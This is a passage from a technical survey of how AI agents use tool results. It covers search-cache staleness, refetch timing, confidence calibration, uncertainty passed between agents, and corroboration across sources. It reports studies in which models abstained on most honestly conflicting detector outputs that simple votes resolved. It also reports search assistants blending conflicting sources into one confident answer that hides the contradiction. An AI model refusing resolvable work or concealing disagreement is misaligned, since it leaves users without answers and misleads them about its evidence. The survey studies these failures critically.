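| Overwriting, matched by exact name | 97.2 | 97.9 | 97.4 |

Reordering the results doubled the retrieval score but made Qwen's answers worse, because both versions were still in its context and it couldn't identify the current one. Showing the dates solved most of this problem. The two models then answered 95.9% and 95.7% of questions correctly, even when results were ranked by similarity alone.

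Overwriting works only if the memory recognises that two statements describe the same fact. When later statements used short names, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", exact matching ranked the current version first only 16.9% of the time. Approximate name matching raised this to 71.4%, and applying it to the question too raised it to 83.1%. Murshed says this last step needs no new components, but it does need a list of names. With 468 names, the method did as well as a memory that always recognised, when storing a statement, which fact it described. With 2,995 names, it fell 19.7 points behind.

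Overwriting can also permanently delete a correct statement if the memory wrongly treats two facts as one. Marking old statements as invalid avoids this but took about twice the storage.

Overwriting keeps whichever version of a fact arrived last, so its retrieval score fell from 97.2% to 48.6% when the old version arrived after the new one for half of the facts. Reordering by date was unaffected by late arrivals, but its score fell to 48.4% when Murshed scrambled the dates.

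### How old commercial search results are

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, measured how quickly changes to a web page reach the answers of commercial AI search services. They put secret codes in pages on their own sites, asked each service about a page, then changed the page and asked again. They also logged every request to the site. OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave old ones for a day or more. All three reused copies of pages across customers, so even a user's first question about a page can get an answer based on an old copy.

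The services largely ignored Cache-Control, a header that specifies how long a saved copy of a page may be reused. On 17 October, during the study, Anthropic's service began refetching the team's pages marked "no-store" for every question.

For about 60% of follow-up questions, OpenAI's service fetched the new version of the page but answered from the old one. Chen and colleagues suspect that it answers from a stored copy and uses the fetch to update that copy for the next question, but they couldn't observe this directly.

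The team also tested sites it didn't control. Eight of these reported a value that only rises, such as the number of blocks in a blockchain, so the team could tell how old an outdated answer was. Google's answers were typically almost current, OpenAI's were about an hour old, and xAI's were about eight hours old. Anthropic's copies were typically about eleven hours old.

Ordinary pages were much harder to judge. The team asked each service to quote changing text from 90 homepages, once at the normal address and once with a random tag added to the address, which forced a new fetch. If only the tagged request returned current text, the team counted the normal answer as stale. If only the normal request returned current text, staleness couldn't explain the tagged request's failure, so these cases show how often the services failed for other reasons.

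| Service | Stale | Failed for another reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20 | 3 |
| xAI | 12 | 4 |
| Google | 17 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 9 |

Stale answers clearly outnumbered the other failures only for Anthropic. Its service also reports when it fetched each page, so the team could check the result directly. Of the copies the service used at the normal addresses, 65% were more than an hour old and 7% were more than a week old. The other services don't report fetch times, so an answer that looks old could also be a misquotation or come from a page the service failed to read. Their unclear results don't show that they used fresher pages.

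### When to fetch again

An agent can decide when to repeat a call from how often the fact changes. Suppose changes occur at random at a constant average rate $\lambda$. Divide a period $t$ into $n$ short intervals. The chance of no change in one interval is about $1-\lambda t/n$, and the chance of no change in any of them is $(1-\lambda t/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-\lambda t}$ as $n$ grows. The chance that the fact has changed is therefore

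$$P(\text{changed})=1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the agent accepts a risk of at most $\varepsilon$, it should fetch again after

$$t^*=\frac{-\ln(1-\varepsilon)}{\lambda}$$

For example, a price that changes every 20 days on average has $\lambda=0.05$ per day. The chance that it has changed is 5% after one day, 30% after a week and 63% after 20 days. If the shop accepts a 10% risk, the agent should check again after 2.1 days. At the same risk, the agent should recheck a stock count that changes four times an hour in less than two minutes.

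The acceptable risk depends on costs. If a lookup costs 5 cents and using an outdated price costs $1 on average, another lookup is worthwhile once the risk exceeds 5%, which takes about a day for this price. This assumes the lookup returns the current value. If it returns a copy already eleven hours old, $t$ starts at eleven hours. That adds about 2 percentage points to the risk for the price, but it makes the copy useless for the stock count.

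In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025), human raters judged whether an assistant should repeat a tool call by considering how much time had passed and how quickly the information changes. Their instructions contrasted stock prices, which may need a new call within seconds, with the list of United Nations members, which rarely changes.

In *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026), Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon built a cache that uses this rule, with a risk limit of 10% for finished answers and 35% for page text. They visited web pages repeatedly to estimate half-lives, the time after which half of the pages have changed: 3 hours for live scores and prices, 15 hours for financial and other news, 16 days for company and policy facts, and 22 days for historical facts. The rate is $\lambda=\ln 2/\text{half-life}$, so a news page reaches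 a 10% risk after about 2.3 hours.

A fact can change much less often than the page it appears on, as when the text around a historical fact changes every few weeks. A language model judged that only 34.3% of the page changes detected after 24 hours would make a stored answer wrong. Checking whether a page has changed before downloading it again would avoid unnecessary downloads, but only 11.3% of servers in a live test confirmed that a page was unchanged.

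Estimating $\lambda$ also takes care because a crawler can detect that a page changed between two visits but not how many times, as *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (2020) points out. If daily visits find a change 60% of the time, the rate is $-\ln(1-0.6)$, or 0.92 changes a day, rather than 0.6.

A constant rate is a bad assumption when changes follow a schedule. Suppose a supplier updates its prices at midnight on the first of each month. An agent that reads a price at 11 p.m. the night before and uses it two hours later has an outdated price list, but the formula puts the risk at 0.3%. Cycles cause a milder version of this problem. For example, a shop's stock changes mostly during opening hours. According to *Timely crawling of high-quality ephemeral new content* (2013), early research on crawlers assumed a constant rate, although one study had noted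 daily and weekly trends.

A single rate also fits badly when some pages change within minutes and others change gradually over weeks. Mansoor and colleagues fitted their rates to changes seen after one hour and tested them at 24 hours. In that test, 3.3% of reused results were stale, compared with 1.4% when they fitted and tested the rates on the same data.

An agent should also recheck a result sooner when it learns that the result may have changed. In the model in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), each unreliable sign that a page has changed lowers the probability that the stored copy is current, just as a certain amount of extra waiting would. For the shop, an email announcing a kettle sale might count as several extra days of waiting, so the agent should check the price before it places the next order.

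## How search and code execution change an agent's confidence

A tool result should raise an agent's confidence only as much as the result justifies. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that agents depart from this standard in opposite directions. Web search made agents more confident in their wrong answers, while running code made them less confident in those answers.

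### Confidence in wrong answers

This finding comes from a pilot study of one small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings. The model answered from memory, then with a prompt that let it call a tool, and then after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers reached with the tool. It used search to answer factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, and a Python interpreter to solve problems from MATH-500 and two years of the AIME mathematics competition.

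Xuan and colleagues averaged the confidence that the model stated on the questions it got wrong in all three settings. Both columns give percentages in the order no tool, prompted, trained.

| Questions | Tool | Accuracy | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 15.5, 34.3, 43.1 | 87.9, 90.1, 94.8 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7, 22.4, 27.4 | 85.9, 91.1, 96.7 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2, 4.4, 18.2 | 96.8, 91.5, 86.8 |
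| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7, 5.8, 19.8 | 96.8, 90.4, 87.9 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4, 48.6, 77.0 | 97.1, 91.3, 89.0 |

The changes were statistically significant, but the model was badly overconfident throughout. Without a tool, it was about 97% sure of its wrong mathematical answers, so its confidence had little room to rise. The trained code agent was still about as sure of its wrong answers as the model without a tool was of its wrong answers to factual questions.

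The measure also leaves out correct answers. An agent that lowered its confidence in every answer by ten points would score better, even if its confidence in correct answers became too low.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A program with a syntax error stops with an error message, so the agent can see that something is wrong. A search nearly always returns text, relevant or not, and that text often shares words with the question. The agent then treats having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

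The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A direct test would compare the agent's confidence after runs that produced error messages with its confidence after runs that didn't. Matsnev, whose agents were also overconfident, suggests that agents tend to justify an action rather than criticise it once they have committed to it. That could explain why an agent is overconfident after a search, but not why its confidence fell after it ran code.

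### Noise in the tool or difficulty of the task

Search and code were never tested on the same questions, so the difference could come from the tasks. Other results help to separate the two, and most of them use expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers sort answers into groups $B_m$ by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps by group size:

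$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If an agent states 90% confidence in each of a hundred stock counts and 60 are right, its ECE is 0.30.

Task difficulty has a large effect on calibration even when the tool stays the same. Xuan and colleagues' trained code agent had an ECE of 0.151 on MATH-500 and 0.692 on AIME 2024. The AIME problems were harder, and the agent's confidence didn't fall enough to match, though the interpreter was no noisier. The agent's ECE on AIME was also higher than the trained search agent's 0.528 on NQ.

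A noisier source can also improve calibration if it contains more of the answers. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions, the search agent was right 34.8% of the time with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.610. With live web search, which Xuan and colleagues consider noisier, it was right 76.2% of the time. At that accuracy, even an agent that was certain of every answer would have an ECE of 0.24.

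*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) tested agents on 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, changing only the search method. With the better method, calibration error fell for seven of nine agents and rose for o3 and Qwen3-32B. GPT-4.1's error fell from 69.0% to 54.7% as its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 35.4%. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) translated the same documents into other languages, which lowered accuracy by roughly 16 to 23 percentage points and raised calibration error.

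In these comparisons, better search changes both how often the agent finds the answer and how much noise it reads. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, isolated the effect of noise by giving two 8-billion-parameter models a passage with the right answer, then adding two bad passages. Irrelevant passages and on-topic passages that didn't answer the question both raised the models' average confidence. Passages supporting a false answer left average confidence roughly unchanged but increased expected calibration error (ECE) the most, by about a third.

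Noise in retrieved text can therefore cause overconfidence on its own. This supports part of Xuan and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between search and code comes from noise. Measuring that would require testing agents with each tool on the same questions, such as sales totals that an agent could either look up in a report or calculate from the records.

The effect of search also varies by subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, finds that search helped on questions about macroeconomics and sports but was often neutral or harmful on politics, science and technology. It also cites work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

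### Stated confidence in browsing agents

Browsing agents are overconfident on hard questions, but their confidence can still show which answers are more likely to be right. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two open models how confident they were in their answers on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. When the models stated 90% to 94% confidence, at most 53.3% of their answers were correct. Almost no answers were correct when stated confidence was below 70%, but accuracy was more than twice the overall average when it was above 95%.

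Ou and colleagues used the agent's confidence to decide when it should restart. In one version of their method, the agent restarted whenever its confidence was below a threshold, up to a total of ten attempts. If no attempt reached the threshold, the method returned the answer with the highest confidence. This version raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 33.8% to 52.1%, with an average of 3.76 attempts. A majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%.

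An agent's confidence is less useful in the middle of a task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks stated an average confidence of 77.05%, but only 30.77% of the tasks succeeded. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 64.99%. At both points, the expected calibration error was almost equal to the gap between average confidence and success rate, so the agents were overconfident at nearly every level of stated confidence.

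Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks.

*Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) compared GPT-5 and Claude models with and without their built-in search. With search, accuracy rose by 13.7 to 33.3 percentage points on questions from before the models' cutoffs, but expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 0.08–0.14 to 0.17–0.27. Kale attributes the increase to overconfidence, but overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of answers that are wrong. GPT-5 with search was wrong 9.3% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.093 of its reported ECE of 0.17. The rest would have to be underconfidence or an error in the calculation.

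Kale's results also suggest that a second search should make an agent less confident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 77.7% of the time after one search and 35.1% after two. The second search probably didn't cause the errors, since models tend to search again when a question is hard.

### Training agents to report their confidence

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents with a reward that depends on both correctness and stated confidence $q$. A correct answer earns $1+\beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr)$ and a wrong one earns $-\beta_2q^2$, with positive weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. A correct answer therefore earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.

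They designed this reward to fix a weakness in an earlier one, which gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts the squared error of the confidence. If an agent has a probability $p$ of being right and states it honestly, the earlier reward averages $p^2$, and the new one averages $p+p^2$ when both weights are 1. On a question where $p$ is 0.1, the earlier reward averages 0.01 for a serious attempt and gives 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. The new reward averages 0.11 for the attempt, so the agent has much more reason to try. Honest reporting maximizes the average new reward only if the two weights are equal. Otherwise, the best stated confidence $q$ is higher or lower than $p$.

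Training with the earlier reward reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE on NQ to 0.091 but also lowered its accuracy from 43.1% to 22.3%. The new reward kept accuracy about the same or improved it. The table compares ordinary search training with the new reward, using the 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

| Model | NQ accuracy (%) | NQ ECE | SimpleQA-verified accuracy (%) | SimpleQA-verified ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
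| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1 → 45.5 | 0.528 → 0.303 | 34.8 → 36.6 | 0.610 → 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1 → 69.3 | 0.363 → 0.238 | 40.7 → 40.9 | 0.441 → 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7 → 45.5 | 0.452 → 0.272 | 42.2 → 41.8 | 0.287 → 0.106 |

The agents did not train on SimpleQA-verified, so the improvement there suggests that they learned something general about their own accuracy. All three also became better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so they did not simply lower every confidence score by the same amount. With live web search, however, Qwen3-4B's AUROC, which measures this ability, fell from 0.825 to 0.765.

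The same reward helped a code agent, but its ECE on AIME 2024 fell only from 0.692 to 0.573. Xuan and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning ability limits how well it can judge its own solutions. They trained only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

### What program output proves

A program's output shows what the code produced from particular data in a particular environment, but not whether the code answers the question. Suppose a shop reorders any item with fewer than 20 units in stock, but the agent writes `stock <= 20`. The program runs without an error and wrongly reorders items with exactly 20 units.

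A test compares the program's output with an expected answer, so passing one is better evidence that the program is correct than running without errors. But the right rule and the wrong one give different results only at a stock level of 20, so a program with the wrong rule still passes tests at 12 and 40.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. Suppose the agent's code is equally likely to be correct or wrong, and a test passes 98% of correct programs and 30% of wrong ones. After a pass, the probability that the code is correct is

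$$\frac{0.5\times0.98}{0.5\times0.98+0.5\times0.30}\approx0.77$$

After a failure, the probability that the code is correct is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.70), or about 0.03. The failure is much stronger evidence than the pass because this test rarely rejects correct code but often accepts wrong code. The table uses invented rates to show how the result changes with other tests.

| Test | Correct code that passes | Wrong code that passes | Probability of correct code after a pass | After a failure |
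|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 30% | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Thorough | 98% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Weak | 98% | 60% | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Too strict | 70% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The too-strict test might require an error message that the task never specified. Nearly a third of the programs that fail it are correct, so an agent that rewrites its code after every failure will often break working code. A benchmark that uses such a test will also mark correct solutions as wrong.

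An agent that writes its own tests may repeat its mistake in them. If it misreads "fewer than 20" as "20 or fewer", its tests will expect an order at 20, and the wrong code will pass. More tests based on the same misreading make the agent more confident without making the code more likely to be correct.

### Failures that don't come from the code

A missing dependency, such as an uninstalled library, stops correct and incorrect programs alike. The resulting error has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability that the code is correct should stay at 0.5. The error message usually names the missing library, so an agent that reads it can recognise the problem.

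An agent that sees only "failed" can't tell whether the code or the environment caused the failure. Suppose 15% of runs fail because of the environment and the original test determines the result of the rest. Correct code then fails 16.7% of the time and wrong code 74.5%. After a failure, there is an 18% chance that the code is correct, compared with 3% if the environment always works.

A flaky test can pass and fail on the same code, for example because it depends on timing or a network connection. Rerunning it helps only if the agent counts every result. Suppose correct code passes 80% of the time, wrong code passes 30% of the time, and each run is independent. One pass raises the probability that the code is correct from 0.5 to 0.73. If the agent runs the test up to three times and stops at the first pass, correct code passes 99.2% of the time, but wrong code passes 65.7% of the time.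 A pass then raises the probability only to 0.60. Three passes in three runs would raise it to 0.95.

### How doubt disappears when a result is passed on

Suppose a forecasting tool reports a 60% chance that a shop will run out of kettles before Friday. One agent summarises this as "The shop will run out of kettles before Friday", and a second agent places an urgent order. The order has a 40% chance of being unnecessary, but the second agent can't tell that from the summary.

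In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the connections between components usually carry only a decision, such as a search query or an answer, and omit how uncertain the component was about it. They call this confidence laundering. A correctly formatted decision can also look more reliable than it is.

Suppose an agent is choosing among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, but it sends the first query both times. The entropy of the choice is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second. The next component receives the same text in both cases, so no calculation based on the query alone can recover this difference in uncertainty.

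That argument is sound, but the next component often also receives the user's question and the search results, so it may detect that the question was ambiguous or that the results disagree. A summary removes this evidence too. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, an agent must find the birthplace of the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight*. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the summary names only Zimmer and gives his birthplace as Germany.

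Shi and colleagues propose passing on part of the model's internal activations along with each decision. To test this, they had a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 600 HotpotQA questions with web search, 20 times each. They labelled a question as uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning, then tested how well a classifier could predict the label from what the model passed on.

| Passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
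|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and internal activations | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The activations contain information that the answer lacks, but the accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. About 79% of the questions counted as uncertain under the threshold that Shi and colleagues report, so if the classifier used the same threshold, it could have reached about 79% accuracy by labeling every question uncertain.

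The experiment doesn't show that a single number is inadequate in principle, because the score it used was less informative than the entropy of the 20 answers. The labels come from that entropy, so passing it on would have predicted them almost perfectly. As with other entropy measures, a model that gave the same false answer 20 times would also count as certain under these labels.

This test also didn't examine whether a second agent makes better decisions when it receives the activations. A chart in the paper shows several models becoming less overconfident after receiving an uncertainty signal, but the paper doesn't describe how the experiment worked. Passing on activations also requires access to the first model's internals and a second model that can use the activations, so it isn't possible with many commercial systems.

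A simpler precaution that works with any model is for the first agent to pass on the tool's result with its original probability, its source and the time the source stored it. In the kettle example, the second agent would receive "60% chance of running out before Friday, from the forecasting tool, based on Monday's stock count".

If the probability comes from the agent itself, it needs correcting first. In Ou and colleagues' study, models that claimed 90% to 94% confidence were right at most 53.3% of the time, so a second agent that took the claim literally would be overconfident too. A developer can reduce this error by checking past answers on similar tasks and replacing each range of stated confidence with the accuracy observed in that range.

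## Checking one source against another

Checking a result on its own misses errors that look plausible, so an agent may also consult a second source. Corroboration is support from a second source whose errors don't depend on the first's. If the inventory system and a sales report both show 12 kettles, their agreement is good evidence only if no single fault could have caused both figures.

### Why agreement needs independent errors

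Suppose the shop's agent asks three sources whether a supplier still makes a certain kettle. Yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and each source is right 80% of the time whichever is true. Their errors are independent if, given the true answer, a mistake by one source doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. All three then report yes with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if the answer is yes and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it is no. By Bayes' rule, the probability of yes after three such reports is

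$$\frac{0.512}{0.512+0.008}\approx0.985$$

If two of the three sources copy the third, all three report yes with probability 0.8 when the true answer is yes and 0.2 when it is no. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, three yes reports make the probability of yes 0.80, the same as one report would.

The agent often doesn't know whether the sources share an origin. If there is a 10% chance that all three draw their data from the same database, the answer they agree on has a 0.95 probability of being correct, so the risk of error is about three times as high as with independent sources.

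If ten sources all agree, and there is the same 10% chance that they share a database, the probability that they are correct is only 0.90. Ten independent sources of this quality would all agree only about 11% of the time, so their agreement raises the chance of a common database from 10% to 51%. Very consistent reports from mediocre sources are therefore a reason to look for a shared origin.

Agreement on an exact number can be much stronger evidence. Suppose two inventory tools are each right 80% of the time and spread their errors evenly over 1,000 wrong counts. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and return the same wrong count in only 0.004%. So if the two counts match, they are almost certainly either correct or wrong because of a shared fault, such as both tools reading a record with a dropped digit.

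### Three ways to combine reports

The simplest rule is a majority vote. With three independent sources that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, and with five it is right 94.2% of the time. But a majority vote gives a poor source as much influence as a good one.

A weighted vote corrects this by giving a source with reliability $r$ the weight

$$w=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

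This weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, so adding up the weights gives the Bayesian answer when the sources are independent and the prior odds are even. A source that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, an 80% source 1.39 and a 95% source 2.94. One 95% source therefore narrowly outweighs two 80% sources that disagree with it, but three would outweigh it.

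However, a tool that was right 99.99% of the time has a weight of 9.2, and it keeps that weight after it breaks unless somebody updates its reliability figure. Outvoting it would then take seven sources that are each right 80% of the time.

When nobody has measured how reliable the sources are, Dawid–Skene estimation can infer it from how they agree and disagree over many questions. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the method in 1979.

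1. Take provisional answers to all the questions, for example from a majority vote.
2. Compare each source's reports with these answers to estimate how often it gives each report for each true answer.
3. Use those error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. Suppose three independent sources answer yes/no questions, and source $i$ is right with probability $r_i$ whatever the true answer is. Sources $i$ and $j$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is $a_{ij}=r_ir_j+(1-r_i)(1-r_j)$. Rearranging gives

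$$2a_{ij}-1=(2r_i-1)(2r_j-1)$$

Three pairs of sources give three equations, and solving them for the first source gives

$$(2r_1-1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

If the first and second sources agree 74% of the time, the first and third 58%, and the second and third 56%, the right-hand side is 0.64. The first source is then right 90% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% for the second and 60% for the third.

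However, −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it would mean the sources are right only 10%, 20% and 40% of the time. Both solutions produce the same agreement rates, so choosing between them requires assuming that the sources are mostly right.

Comparing sources fails to identify the accurate ones when half or more share an error. Suppose two of four tools always return the right answer and the other two always return the same wrong answer. Every question splits the tools two against two. If the pairs swapped roles, the split would look the same, so no calculation based only on the reports can identify the accurate pair. If three tools share the error, the accurate tool is the one that always disagrees, so a method that relies on agreement rates it as nearly always wrong. Past accuracy records don't identify the accurate tools either if all four were reliable before the fault began.

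### Conflicting security detectors

In *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, Zhang (2026) tested how language models handle such conflicts. Three detectors classified network flows, which are records of traffic between computers, as harmless or as one of five types of attack. A fourth could only label a flow as normal or anomalous. On clean data, the first three were right more than 99% of the time and the fourth 81% of the time.

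Zhang then replaced the outputs of one, two or three detectors with a shared wrong answer, which labelled attacks as harmless and harmless traffic as a randomly chosen type of attack. The models received each detector's output, type and stated confidence, then either classified the flow or abstained, which passed it to a human analyst. Abstentions counted as errors. The main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen models of 3 and 14 billion parameters for comparison.

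The table gives accuracy in percent when the same detectors stayed corrupted for a whole block of flows. The last five rows use an additional check, explained below.

| Method | None corrupted | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 71 | 31 | 0 |
| Reliability-weighted vote | 100 | 98 | 53 | 7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 100 | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 72 | 29 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97 | 50 | 16 | 0 |
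| Check as a fifth voter | 100 | 100 | 86 | 53 |
| Check with a fixed rule | 100 | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Check with Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 100 | 91 | 87 |
| Check with Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 100 | 90 | 84 |
| Check alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Dawid–Skene estimation handled one corrupted detector perfectly but failed with two, as expected from the argument above. It did better, at 84%, when the corrupted pair varied from flow to flow, probably because no two detectors then shared errors consistently.

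With even one detector corrupted, the two models did worse than the weighted vote. With one or two corrupted, most of their errors were abstentions and few were corrupted labels, but with three they gave the corrupted label for about half the flows. Step-by-step reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 50% to 88% with one corrupted detector, but with three it made both models give the corrupted label more often.

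Some abstentions are reasonable because the models knew nothing about a flow except what the detectors reported. When the detectors split two against two, it may be right to let a human analyst decide. The abstentions are harder to defend on 300 flows where the detectors disagreed without any corruption. Llama abstained on 63% of these flows, although the weighted vote and Dawid–Skene estimation were both at least 99% accurate.

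The models also abstained more when a wrong answer came with higher confidence. When Zhang corrupted one detector and gave its wrong answer a confidence of 0.5, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 1% of flows, compared with 13% at 0.99. No model adopted the wrong label on more than 9% of flows at any confidence, so raising the confidence led models to abstain rather than accept the label. The 14-billion-parameter model abstained more than the smaller one at every level. In the earlier tests, models may have accepted a broken tool's output because no other tool contradicted it.

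Zhang also read the models' explanations. When the models abstained on corrupted evidence, 94% of the explanations cited a conflict between tools, even if three of the four agreed. When they followed a corrupted label, 95% cited the number of tools that agreed. Such explanations don't always reveal why a model answered as it did, but they fit the pattern of errors.

### Adding a check that the tools can't affect

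Zhang's remedy compares each flow directly with known examples. For a flow $x$ and a candidate label $y$, the check calculates

$$T(x,y)=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest known flow with any other label}}{\text{distance to the nearest known flow with label }y}$$

A score above 1 supports the label. For example, a flow that is 2 units from the nearest known port scan and 6 from the nearest flow of any other kind scores 6 / 2 = 3 for port scan. The corrupted detectors can't change this score because it is computed from the raw traffic data.

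The system first counts each detector's vote equally, ignoring its stated confidence. It accepts the winning label if no more than a quarter of the vote conflicts with it and the check supports it. Otherwise, either a fixed rule or a language model decides. The fixed rule picks the higher-scoring of the two leading labels if its score exceeds 1, and otherwise abstains.

This helped both models in every condition with corrupted detectors, but the fixed rule matched or beat the models until three of the four detectors were corrupted. With two corrupted, the models were 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than the rule. With three corrupted, Qwen was 4 or 8 points more accurate than the rule, depending on the type of corruption, and only the 8-point difference was statistically significant. On the 300 honest disagreements, the rule was 99% accurate and Llama was 71% accurate.

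These gains are less impressive because the check alone classified every flow correctly, as the last row of the table shows, so an agent could have ignored the detectors. Even with a perfect check, the models sometimes failed to benefit because they misread it. In an earlier version of the system, they adopted the corrupted label on 307 flows that they had to decide, although the check favoured the right label every time. In 88% of these cases, the model's explanation cited the check as support for the wrong label.

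Zhang then made the check unreliable by mislabelling 5% to 30% of its known examples, which lowered its accuracy to between 90% and 59%. With no more than one corrupted detector, the system became about as inaccurate as the check, because it let the check overrule detectors that were right. Counting the check as a fifth vote instead gave an accuracy of at least 98%. With two or three corrupted detectors, letting the check test the leading labels worked better than counting it as a vote. The better design therefore depends on how often the check fails and how many tools are likely to fail together, and a developer has to measure both.

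The check is also independent of the detectors only for some kinds of fault. It protects against a detector that somebody has tampered with, but an attacker who disguises the traffic could fool both the check and the detectors. Similarly, a second inventory program protects the shop against a bug in the first, but not against a delivery that nobody entered in the database.

A summary of the tools' outputs isn't an independent check either. In a pilot test with three corrupted detectors, Zhang showed the models a probability that was calculated from the detectors' outputs and so contained no new evidence. The models followed the corrupted majority on nearly every flow.

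Zhang's experiment used laboratory traffic from 2017 and artificial faults. It tested compressed open models of at most 14 billion parameters, and larger models may weigh the same evidence differently.

### Copied articles and shared origins

Web sources often share an error because they copy one another. If a news agency wrongly reports that a kettle maker has closed, thirty newspapers may print the story, and a search will return what looks like thirty confirmations.

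In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) call the original source of a claim its evidence root. They audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed the service's own correctness test, but 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that led back to one root. The audit covers one mainly Chinese service, and because it includes only answers that passed the test, it doesn't show how often copied sources produce wrong answers.

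The number of pages an agent cites doesn't show whether those pages support its answer. *LongSearchEval* (Liu, Li and Tan, 2026) tested 16 models on long web searches. Grok-4.20 cited the most pages, an average of 14.3 per task, but scored 48.3 out of 100 for answers that the cited pages supported. GPT-6.1-Sol cited an average of 10.4 pages and scored 68.8.

Repetition can sway models even when they have sensible preferences among sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on conflicting information and found that they preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media. Repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse this preference. Schuster's remedy reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

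Only some models benefit from being told that reports are copies. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) asked models to judge claims about invented people, so the reports were almost their only evidence. Two small models accepted far more false claims when given three reports instead of one, and ignored a note that all the reports were reprints of a single story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. Because the note gave the reports' origin, the test doesn't show whether Gemini could have discovered it.

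*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) finds that an instruction to discount copies can also weaken the effect of evidence that isn't a copy. A program can avoid this by grouping reports by origin and passing only one from each group to the model. But if it wrongly groups two separate investigations of the kettle maker together, the agent loses a genuine confirmation.

### Answers that blend conflicting sources

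When sources disagree, an agent may hide the disagreement by combining them into one confident answer, which Zhao and colleagues call source blending. For example, if one page lists a kettle's capacity as 1.5 litres and another lists it as 1.7, the agent might answer 1.7 and cite both pages. A reader can't tell from the answer that one of the cited pages contradicts it.

In the Yuanbao audit, 32 of the 256 answers (12.5%) ignored a conflict between sources. This figure understates the problem because the audit stopped checking each answer at its first failure, so it never checked for conflicts in the 112 answers that had missing citations or too few independent sources. Sources conflicted in 54 of the other 144 answers. Of these, 32 didn't mention the conflict, 16 mentioned it without properly explaining which source supported which position, one weighed the sources badly, and only five handled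 the conflict well.

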